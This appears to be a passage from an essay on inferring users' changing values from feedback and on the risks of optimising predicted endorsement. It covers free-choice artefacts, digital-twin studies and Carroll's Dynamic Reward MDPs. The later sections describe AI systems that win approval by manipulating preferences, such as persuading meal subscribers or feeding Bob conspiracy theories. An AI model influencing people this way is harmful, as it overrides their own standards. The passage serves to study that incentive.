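| Changed belief | She thinks the salad is no healthier than the burger (h = 0) | Check the facts and tell her if she is wrong |
| Changed reporting | She now taps whatever the app lists first, which is the burger (b = −2.8) | Reorder the list and ask again |

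All three explanations give a lead of −1.4, so they produce the same record. Recording more lunches wouldn't distinguish them, because a changing w, a changing h or a changing b can each reproduce any sequence of leads.

Questions about other meals would better show whether Alice's values or her beliefs have changed. If she no longer cares about health, she should also start choosing pastries over fruit at breakfast. If she has only changed her mind about whether salads are healthy, her breakfasts should stay the same. But this test assumes that she cares equally about health at every meal. She may instead have decided to eat carefully at breakfast and enjoy her lunches, in which case her unchanged breakfasts would wrongly suggest that only her beliefs had changed.

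Language models also have to resolve such ambiguities when they read a person's history. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on made-up users whose choices always paired a value with a superficial feature. For example, a user might repeatedly prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model had to predict whether the user would prefer a harmless, informal tool or a fair, formal one. On average, the models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, and all nine did worse than chance. Telling them to go by the underlying value helped somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

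Both predictions fit the users' histories perfectly, so treating the one based on values as correct is a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but these models did not make it by default. A model that attributes Alice's choices to a surface feature of her lunches may miss a change in her values, or infer a change when only the menu is different.

### The kidney-allocation study

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows how hard these distinctions are to make with real people. Participants compared hypothetical patients described by eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled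 the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

The reversal rate was 6–20%, and reversals were more common when a scenario set more considerations against each other. Keswani and colleagues take this and similar patterns as evidence that the reversals are not just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose values never change. If one patient leads by two points, the person picks the other about 12% of the time, and if the lead is half a point, about 38%. The reversals are therefore weak evidence of any change in values.

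The changes in people's choices between sessions are better evidence. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfectly steady decline). With only 60 choices per model, noise would cause some disagreement, but a constant amount of noise would cause as much between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones. So something probably did change, though not by much on average.

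People also seemed to change in different ways. Keswani and colleagues divided them by how consistently they answered the repeated scenarios and by how stable their fitted models were.

- Those who answered consistently, 196 people in all, relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- Another 55 people answered inconsistently, but their models stayed fairly stable. They used many features in every session.
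- The remaining 153 answered inconsistently and had unstable models, with large changes in the weight they seemed to give each feature.

The changing weights in the last group are difficult to interpret. If someone answers erratically, the weights fitted to 60 of their choices will fluctuate even when their values are fixed. However, models trained on one session predicted this group's later choices less accurately as time passed, with a clear trend for three of the four training sessions. A constant level of noise wouldn't cause this decline, though growing carelessness could.

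The study could not establish which changes were moral learning. Someone who looks at little besides years of life gained after a hundred cases may have worked out that this matters most, or may be tired and find it easier to compare one feature than eight. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow the later choices if the person has learned something, but the earlier ones if the person has stopped paying attention. People in the erratic group may not have formed settled views yet, or may have thought carefully about each case and reached different conclusions. The researchers conclude that one can't tell why a person changed from choices alone, even over several sessions.

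All of this happened within about two weeks, with laypeople judging imaginary patients. A feedback history covering years would probably contain larger changes, but also more events that could explain them.

### The free-choice artefact

Sometimes a measurement method creates an apparent change in preferences. The best-known case comes from research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. Since 1956, psychologists have asked people to rate or rank some items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item typically moves up and the rejected one moves down. Many researchers concluded that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

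*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each have a fixed preference for one of two posters, but each time someone asks, they have only a 70% chance of naming their real favourite. Their first ratings are too coarse to show which poster each person prefers, so a researcher expects their later answers to split evenly.

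When the researcher asks them to choose, 70 people pick their real favourite and 30 pick the other poster. When the researcher asks again, 49 of the 70 (70%) and 9 of the 30 (30%) repeat their choice, so 58 of the 100 agree with their earlier choice. The first choice revealed something about preferences people already had, but because 58 is more than the expected 50, it can look as if choosing a poster made them like it more.

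The expected figure can be further from 50% than this. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, but even children with fixed preferences would pick it only about a third of the time. If a child picks sticker A over B, the possible rankings of the three are ABC, ACB and CAB, and the rejected sticker, B, beats C in only one of them.

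Chen and Risen addressed this with a control group that made the same choice after the second ranking instead of before it. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, the prints had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which the choice could not have caused. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, where students knew they would get the print they picked, the averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance.

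Chen and Risen also tried to prove that the method always exaggerates change in this direction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the proof. The result holds when people's first ratings of the two items are equal. When the first ratings differ, part of the gap may be error, so the gap tends to shrink when people rate the items again. This shrinkage can outweigh the artefact and even make it look as if people came to like their chosen item less. The original method is still unreliable, but its errors can go in either direction.

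Later studies that controlled for the artefact suggest that choosing does change preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with no evidence of publication bias. The effect probably doesn't apply to every choice. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large experiment with lotteries for real money. Each lottery was randomly paired with one that was clearly better or clearly worse, so the first choice was obvious. Having picked or rejected the lottery made almost no difference to whether people later preferred it to a new one. This suggests that merely picking something isn't enough to change preferences, at least for monetary gambles, and that the effect may depend on difficult choices or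 less clearly defined options.

A real effect can also be partly temporary. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked people to rate two snacks side by side while deciding between them. These ratings were further apart than people's initial ratings, but moved part of the way back soon afterwards. Feedback that Alice gives while making a difficult decision may therefore exaggerate how much her preferences have changed.

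Developers can easily repeat the free-choice mistake with a feedback history. Suppose they select users who once picked burgers over salads, and find that these users later rate burgers higher than they did at the start. The increase may reflect a change in values, or the effect of burgers the assistant has suggested since. But some of the increase would appear even if nothing had changed, because the developers selected these users based on one noisy report of their preferences.

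### The system's influence on the record

A feedback history also depends on how the system behaved while collecting it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

A larger record of the same kind may not correct this error. Suppose an assistant reassures its users whenever they worry about their diets, and 30% of the users it reassures give up the diet within a month. Two transition rules fit this equally well:

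- Worried users have a 30% chance of giving up, whatever the assistant does.
- Worried users have a 30% chance of giving up if the assistant reassures them, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

The rules differ only in what they predict for worried users who get no reassurance, and the record contains no such users. Data from another million users of the same assistant would not show which rule is right. Yet under the first rule the assistant has no effect on whether people keep to their diets, while under the second it causes most of the failures.

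Variation in the assistant's behaviour helps show how that behaviour affects users, but it can also mislead. Suppose the assistant reassures only the dieters who sound worried, and 30% of them give up their diets, compared with 5% of the others. The reassurance may be responsible, or people who worry about a diet may already be close to abandoning it. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when the same factor affects both how the system behaves and how the person changes.

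Developers could instead compare equally worried users, provided that some got reassurance and others didn't, and that the record includes everything about the users that affected the assistant's replies. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so similar users get different replies. But if those replies differ only slightly in how they word the reassurance, the comparison reveals little about what would happen without it.

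### Which extra data help

**Repeated questions** help to separate noise from lasting change. People's values rarely change within twenty minutes, so the rate of reversals within a session gives an estimate of the noise. A higher rate of reversals months later suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show whether it was a value, a belief or a way of answering. Answering the questions may also change people's values. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that people's food choices best fit a model in which each choice raises the value of the chosen item and lowers that of the rejected one.

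**Stated reasons** can help to distinguish beliefs from values. If Alice says she has found out how much sugar is in the salad dressing, her beliefs have probably changed, and if she says life is too short for salads, her values may have. But people's accounts don't always match their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them. The scores differed most from the fitted models among the people who answered most consistently. These people seemed to use only a few features but named more, although the differences between groups were only borderline significant. And if the assistant talked Alice out of her worries, she may sincerely give its arguments as her own reasons.

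**Randomised exposure** addresses confounding directly. If the assistant reassures a random half of its worried users, the two halves should be alike in other respects. If 30% of the reassured users and 5% of the others then give up their diets, reassurance raised the rate by about 25 percentage points on average. But the experiment doesn't show which users gave up because of it. If reassurance never helps anyone keep to a diet, about five of every 30 reassured users who gave up would have done so anyway, and Alice could be one of them. The result also applies only to the messages the assistant tried and the period of the experiment.

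**Periods without the system** give some idea of how people's values would have changed without it. Their timing should be random or fixed in advance, because users who choose to take a break may do so when their lives are changing for other reasons. A break also doesn't undo earlier influence. Under the mere exposure rule, for example, Alice could like burgers just as much after a month without the assistant as she did before the break, which would look like evidence that the assistant had no effect. Her choices from before she started using the assistant are a better guide to what she was like without its influence, but they can't show how she would have changed since.

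Even complete data on how people behave with and without a system's influence would not separate their goals from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three explanations fit a person who acts one way normally and another way under influence. In Alice's case, the first is that she now has different goals and pursues them competently. The second is that the assistant has taken over her decisions but, by coincidence, steers her towards what she now wants. The third is that she wants what she always wanted, and the assistant has led her to act against it. A randomised experiment could show that the assistant's reassurance changes what people like Alice order, but that result would fit all three explanations.

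## Predicted endorsement: what it means and how accurate it is

Alice's feedback history alone can't show why she gave up her diet, so a designer might ask whether she will endorse the decision later. That question has at least three versions with different answers, and "predicted endorsement" can refer to any of them.

Suppose the assistant has to predict whether Alice, asked in six months, will say she is glad she dropped the diet. Let E be the event that she says yes, and let h be her feedback history so far.

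- A **plain forecast**, P(E | h), estimates what she will say, given everything likely to happen in the meantime. That includes whatever the assistant is likely to do.
- A **conditional forecast**, P(E | h, do(a)), estimates what she will say if the assistant takes action a. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets the action deliberately, so the estimate concerns the action's effect.
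- An estimate of **idealised endorsement**, P(E | h, I), concerns what she would say under improved conditions I. For example, she might fully understand the health risks, picture both ways of living vividly and have plenty of time to think.

Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of saying yes if the assistant soothes her worries and a 30% chance if it gives her the health facts. The assistant currently picks one or the other at random with equal probability, so the plain forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Even if she is given the facts, she may only skim them after a late shift. If she absorbed them completely, her chance of saying yes might be only 10%.

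| Quantity | Estimate for Alice | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 60% | Wait six months and ask her |
| Conditional forecast | 90% if soothed, 30% if informed | Randomise the messages across many users, then ask them |
| Idealised endorsement | 10% | No direct check, because nobody meets the conditions |

The plain forecast depends on the assistant's own habits. If developers changed the assistant so that it always soothed people, the forecast would rise to 90% even though nothing about Alice today had changed. The conditional forecasts show which action would produce more approval, so acting on them can create an incentive to influence her. Neither kind of forecast shows whether her approval would be well informed. Philosophers have mostly turned to idealised endorsement to address that question.

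### The case for idealised endorsement

People often want things because they have made a mistake. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, or that clear liquids would help. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. It seems natural to say that drinking them is good for Lonnie, even though he doesn't want to yet.

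Roderick Firth had earlier used idealisation to explain morality. *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone's life feels. It is also impartial, free of passions towards particular people, consistent, and otherwise normal. The definition isn't circular, because the observer needs no prior knowledge of right and wrong. But an impartial observer is a poor guide to whether Alice in particular should spend her evenings on salads or burgers.

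Railton's idealised adviser, A+, is a version of an actual person, A, with full knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's real situation.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that the last step is there to avoid a problem called the conditional fallacy. Becoming ideal can change what a person needs. For example, the real Alice might benefit from a lesson on nutrition that a fully informed Alice would not need. So an assistant that has a language model play a fully informed Alice should ask what she would want for the real Alice, rather than copy the choices she would make for herself.

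Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealisation to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where the results agree. Its builders would not have to write down the right values, and the approach leaves room for moral progress. An AI built to carry out the values of ancient Athens would have helped preserve slavery, while one that extrapolated those values might not have.

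### Objections and replies

The result of idealising someone may depend on the order of the steps. Suppose Alice first spends a month with a relative who is recovering from a heart attack, then a month cooking long dinners with friends. She might come to see food mainly as a matter of health, and the dinners as a temptation. If the two months came in the opposite order, she might conclude that good meals are worth some risk. She ends up with the same information either way, so "what a fully informed Alice would want" may not have a single answer.

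Yudkowsky anticipated this. He used "spread" to mean how unpredictable an extrapolation is, and he intended the AI to act only where the results mostly agree. That seems the right response, but nobody knows how much the AI could still act on.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that there may be no vantage point from which to compare all the lives a person could lead. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, contrasts choosing between lives with choosing between ice cream flavours. Someone can try liquorice and peach and choose between them without becoming a different person. But fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people's feelings takes a particular kind of character, and so does fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that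 no independent personality would be left to prefer one of them.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt their friends. A blunt person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want. Norlin compares this to telling people who hate chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

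Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests a more modest standard, in which the adviser knows everything the real person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related worry. The worry is that these theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu treats personal ideals as part of a person's motivation. In that case, a blunt person already has a reason to listen to the adviser if they wish they were kinder, but not otherwise.

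Someone also has to decide what counts as ideal. Perhaps the ideal Alice should be calm, because cravings distort judgement. Or perhaps she should feel her cravings at full strength, because otherwise she can't appreciate what she would be giving up. These two Alices may disagree about the diet, and learning more about nutrition won't tell us which of them to trust. If the real Alice picks the conditions, her present confusions affect the result, but if an idealised Alice picks them, the designer must first say how to idealise her, which is circular. Checking that Alice approves of the process afterwards doesn't help much, since she would also approve of successful brainwashing.

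Defenders can reply that many useful concepts have unclear boundaries. Reasonable ways of idealising Lonnie may give different answers about his career, but they will surely give the same answer about the milk. This reply works best for small corrections. If Alice has a false belief about how much salt a soup contains, the assistant can tell her the truth and ask again, so it doesn't have to predict what a better-informed Alice would say. The more the imagined person differs from the real one, the more the answer depends on the designer's choices and the harder it is to check.

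### How well people predict themselves

An assistant could also ask Alice what she expects to approve of in six months. She knows a great deal about herself, but people make some known errors when they predict their own preferences.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) describe one of these in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. People understand that their tastes will change, but underestimate by how much. In the paper's simplest model, the enjoyment a person predicts is a weighted average:

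predicted = (1 − α) × enjoyment with future tastes + α × enjoyment with present tastes.

If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects no change. Suppose Alice is hungry, and a burger would give her 8 points of enjoyment out of 10 now, but only 3 tomorrow, straight after lunch. With α = 0.4, she predicts that tomorrow's burger will give her 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 points, so she may order one for then that she won't much want.

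*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) found this pattern in office workers choosing snacks for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose picked more unhealthy snacks, even for times when they could expect to be full. So a promise or prediction that Alice makes during a craving partly reflects the craving.

Over longer periods, people also seem to expect too little change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. For personality, values and tastes, people of a given age predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only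 $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

These comparisons rely heavily on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked the personality results against a study that had followed people for about ten years and found a similar amount of change, but they had no such check for values.

Even if everyone's memory were perfect, sensible people would often predict less change than they later report. If Alice's interest in healthy food is equally likely to rise or fall by two points over the next decade, her best single forecast is no change, although she is certain to change by two points. To show a real bias, researchers need to follow the same people and find a pattern in their errors, such as forecasts that lean towards their mood at the time.

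The human data that Li and colleagues collected for HorizonBench would allow such a test over a few months. Participants rated their current preferences and forecast their own later ratings, up to twelve weeks ahead. When a rating differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more, they could explain why. Li and colleagues note that projection bias would make forecasts flatter than the later ratings, but they don't report how accurate the forecasts were. Flatter forecasts alone wouldn't prove a bias, because noise makes actual ratings vary more than a good forecast should. The sample is also narrow, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

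### Simulated individuals

A language model that has read a lot about someone might predict their answers without asking them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would.

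The best-known result from the original version is that the simulations were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score compares how often the simulations matched people's answers with how often people gave the same answers again two weeks later. If Alice repeats her answers 80% of the time and her simulation matches them 68% of the time, the simulation scores 85% (68/80).

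An updated version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures.

| Basis for predicting a person's GSS answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics, such as age and party | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
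| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting someone's answers from their demographics is barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Adding the interview and surveys closes about 65% of the gap between the demographic simulation and how consistently people repeat their own answers, so the simulations do capture something about individuals. But the added information did not improve predictions in the economic games, where money was at stake. The average error was 0.29 with all the information and 0.27 with only demographics, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

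Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from a broader test. They used "digital twins", language models each given a real person's answers from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of responses to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a particular article.

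Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only demographics scored 0.746. The person's answers to hundreds of extra questions therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

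They did help somewhat in telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. This measure is more demanding than correlating one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. Nearly everyone rates honesty above gossip, so a twin that reproduces only this shared ranking will match the general pattern of Alice's answers without predicting whether she values honesty more than her neighbour does.

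The two studies used different models and questions. Park and colleagues' updated simulations used a newer model and predicted answers to a standard survey on politics, religion and family. Many of the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' work were new and less related to participants' earlier answers. Newer models have not removed the problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, on the same dataset and again found weak correlations on individual questions and too little variation between twins. An assistant would probably predict Alice's views on familiar subjects quite well and do much worse on an unusual personal decision.

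Knowledge of people in general can also be mistaken for knowledge of one person. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This could happen even if the model had no information about the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two lives. Two people picked at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the popular life will agree with 70% of people and be wrong about the other 30%.

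To make conditional forecasts, a model has to predict how people respond to different treatments, such as being soothed or being informed. Simulations based on demographics tend to exaggerate the effects of experiments. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys removed about 46% of this exaggeration, though the margin of error was wide (27% to 73%). Peng and colleagues note that in the original test of *Twin-2K-500*, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. So if a simulation gave Alice a 90% chance of approving after reassurance and a 30% chance after hearing the facts, the true difference could well be smaller.

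A person's agreement with a system's account of them is weak evidence that the account is accurate. *From Weights to Words* (2026) inferred people's preferences from their choices, summarised them in plain language and let people give feedback. The feedback improved predictions of further choices for moral dilemmas but not for films. Yet people preferred the summaries that used their feedback in both cases, and by about twice the margin for films. Alice might agree that she is "someone who puts enjoyment first", for example, even if that description doesn't help predict what she will choose.

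These studies also provide little evidence about predictions of the distant future. Park and colleagues compared the simulations with answers from the same period, and the methods ranked the same when checked against answers from two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* notes that this kind of test doesn't follow people over time. To forecast whether Alice will approve of something in six months, an assistant has to model her as she is now and predict how she will change. High accuracy on today's answers shows only that it can do the first.

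### Forecasts of social values

Surveys repeated over decades allow longer forecasts, though for populations rather than individuals. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) used a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to estimate opinions in years when the General Social Survey (GSS) had not asked a question. For example, the GSS had stopped asking about busing Black and white children to the same schools, and the model's estimate for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll that year. But the model was trained after 2019, so its training text may have contained hints about recent opinion.

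Another test gave GPT-3.5 the figures for 16 GSS questions up to 2010 and asked for the 2024 results. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming that nothing had changed since 2010. It tended to underestimate the change. Again, the model was trained on text written up to September 2021, so this was not a true fourteen-year forecast.

GPT-4o provided a cleaner test, because its training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. Given this history, GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance of a figure between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was about 55%. Acceptance had fallen since 2021 among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and by ten points among adults under 30.

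Part of the fall may come from the GSS's move from in-person interviews towards online answers. NORC, which runs the survey, reports that a sample who answered only online gave different responses to some questions. But other polls also show a fall. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) cites figures showing that support for same-sex marriage has fallen by 6 points among independents, and moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relationships by 8. This example shows that a steady trend lasting decades can lead to a very confident mistake, but it covers only one question and an old model, so it can't tell us how often value forecasts fail.

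In the 2024 survey, 67% of people in the highest income group accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the lowest. Income is linked to education and much else, so this difference doesn't show that becoming richer changes anyone's mind. Acceptance might still rise again as people become richer, and a defender of value forecasting might say that the reversal is only a disturbance and that AI should aim for what people would value with more wealth, better information and time to reflect.

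The reply also replaces a forecast of what people will endorse with a claim about what they would endorse under ideal conditions. Anyone who treats the rise up to 2021 as the real direction and the later fall as a disturbance has already decided which changes count as improvements. That judgement may be correct, but survey data can't establish it. If a forecaster can blame every miss on imperfect conditions, no result can count against the theory, so its past successes aren't evidence for it.

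### When nobody can ask the person

Doctors sometimes have to act on predicted preferences because the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. They usually ask a close relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared people's own choices in hypothetical medical situations with their surrogates' predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

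In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a tool to improve on this, which would use surveys to estimate which treatment people similar to the patient tend to want. It might be more accurate, and it could relieve families of some of the burden of deciding. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) suggest adapting a language model to the individual patient, using material such as their own writing.

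Critics say accuracy is not enough. In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Sharadin (2018) argues that facts about similar people are the wrong kind of basis for a treatment decision, just as most of us would object to convicting a man merely because he was in a crowd where most people were guilty. A personalised predictor partly avoids this objection by using evidence about the patient. Others object that a predictor may ignore the reasons the patient would have considered. In *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* (2022), Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that such concerns don't justify rejecting the tool. They have a good case when a relative who knows the patient uses the predictor as advice, because the relative can notice when the statistics don't fit.

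Treating an unconscious patient is probably the best case for acting on predicted endorsement, for reasons that mostly don't apply to Alice. The patient can't answer and the decision can't wait, so a predictor only has to improve on relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time. An assistant can ask Alice what she wants, so its predictions have to compete with her answers. The prediction also can't change the patient's views before the doctors act on it, whereas an assistant's messages may change Alice's over the following months.

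Even the medical case depends on what the developers choose to predict. The usual target is what the patient would have chosen with the values they had before losing consciousness. If the developers instead trained the predictor on whether patients approved of their treatment afterwards, the treatment would help to produce the approval used to judge it. Patients who survive may come to value a life they would once have refused, and those who die can't give feedback. The predictor could therefore learn to favour treatments that survivors later approve of.

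The medical case therefore supports using a prediction when nobody can get the person's answer, provided that it predicts what the person wanted before anyone acted on the prediction. If Alice is on a flight and her assistant has to order her lunch for a meeting, it can reasonably choose what it thinks she would pick. Once she has landed, it should ask her. The patient preference predictor does not justify overruling her answer based on a prediction that she will approve in six months.

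## Why optimising for predicted endorsement rewards changing the person

Suppose an assistant could predict perfectly how much Alice would approve of each action in six months. Letting it choose the action with the highest predicted approval would still be risky, because an action can gain her approval by changing what she wants instead of giving her what she already wants.

The assistant's score for an action a is the conditional forecast from the last section. We can split it by the preference state θ that Alice may be in when she gives her verdict:

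P(E | h, do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ later | h, do(a)) × P(E | θ, a).

The first factor is the chance that Alice ends up in state θ, and the second is the chance that someone in that state approves of what the assistant did. An action can raise the score by raising either factor, and we can't tell which from the sum.

A hypothetical meal company has 1,000 subscribers, and its assistant can follow one of two plans for six months. The first plan is to deliver the dishes people already like, which leaves their tastes unchanged. Afterwards, 70% approve, and the rest complain about late or missing dishes. The second plan is to send daily messages persuading people to want cheap ready meals, and then deliver those. Ready meals are easy to supply, so people who want them are easy to please. Afterwards, 90% approve of this plan, but only 10% would have approved of it beforehand.

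| Plan | Approval by people's original standards | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Serve present wishes | 70% | 70% |
| Persuade people to want ready meals | 10% | 90% |

Persuasion wins by 20 points. It is 60 points worse by the subscribers' original standards, but changing those standards adds 80 points. At least 800 of the 1,000 subscribers must have switched from disapproving of the plan to approving of it.

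The assistant predicted correctly. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If the company tried each plan on a random half of its subscribers, it would find that the forecasts of 70% and 90% were both right.

Better prediction makes the problem worse here. An assistant that assumed people's tastes were fixed would forecast 10% approval for persuasion and serve people's present wishes instead. It would choose persuasion only if it predicted at least 60 of the 80 points of change.

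### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues created a formal model for studying this problem. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the chance of moving from one state to another and a reward for each move. In an MDP, the reward function never changes. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

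- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible preference states
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), the probability of each next state of the world and the person, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a separate reward function for each θ in Θ

The transition function T works like the transition rule in the state-space model, but it also covers the outside world. The main new feature is that each preference state includes an evaluation of every step, even steps that happen while the person is in a different state. So Alice, while on her diet, can have a view about what the assistant should do if she stops caring about her health.

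These evaluations may conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer must then decide which evaluation to use.

They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. This inaction policy produces a probability distribution over the courses the person's preference states could take. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person. In the meal example, persuasion is the only plan with the highest score, so the objective creates an influence incentive if people's tastes would have stayed the same if the assistant had done nothing.

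### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the model with the example of Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary outlook. Under each outlook, Bob rates these actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | +10 |
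| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, whereas Bob the believer always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best for both, so it is unclear which policy is right.

A designer could add up the rewards in at least three ways. Real-time reward uses Bob's view at each step, Σ R_{θ_t}. Final reward judges every step by Bob's view at the end, Σ R_{θ_H}, where H is the horizon, or the number of steps the system takes into account. Initial reward judges every step by his view at the start, Σ R_{θ_0}. Over three steps, the totals are:

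| Objective | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, starting with ordinary Bob | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final reward, starting with ordinary Bob | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Initial reward, starting with ordinary Bob | −300 | 30 |
| Initial reward, starting with Bob as a believer | 300 | −300 |

The case for **real-time reward** is that Bob at each moment is the one who has to live through it. But a system that maximises this reward over three steps will influence him, accepting one angry reaction in exchange for two delighted ones. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and leaving Bob alone earns 20, so the incentive appears only at the third step.

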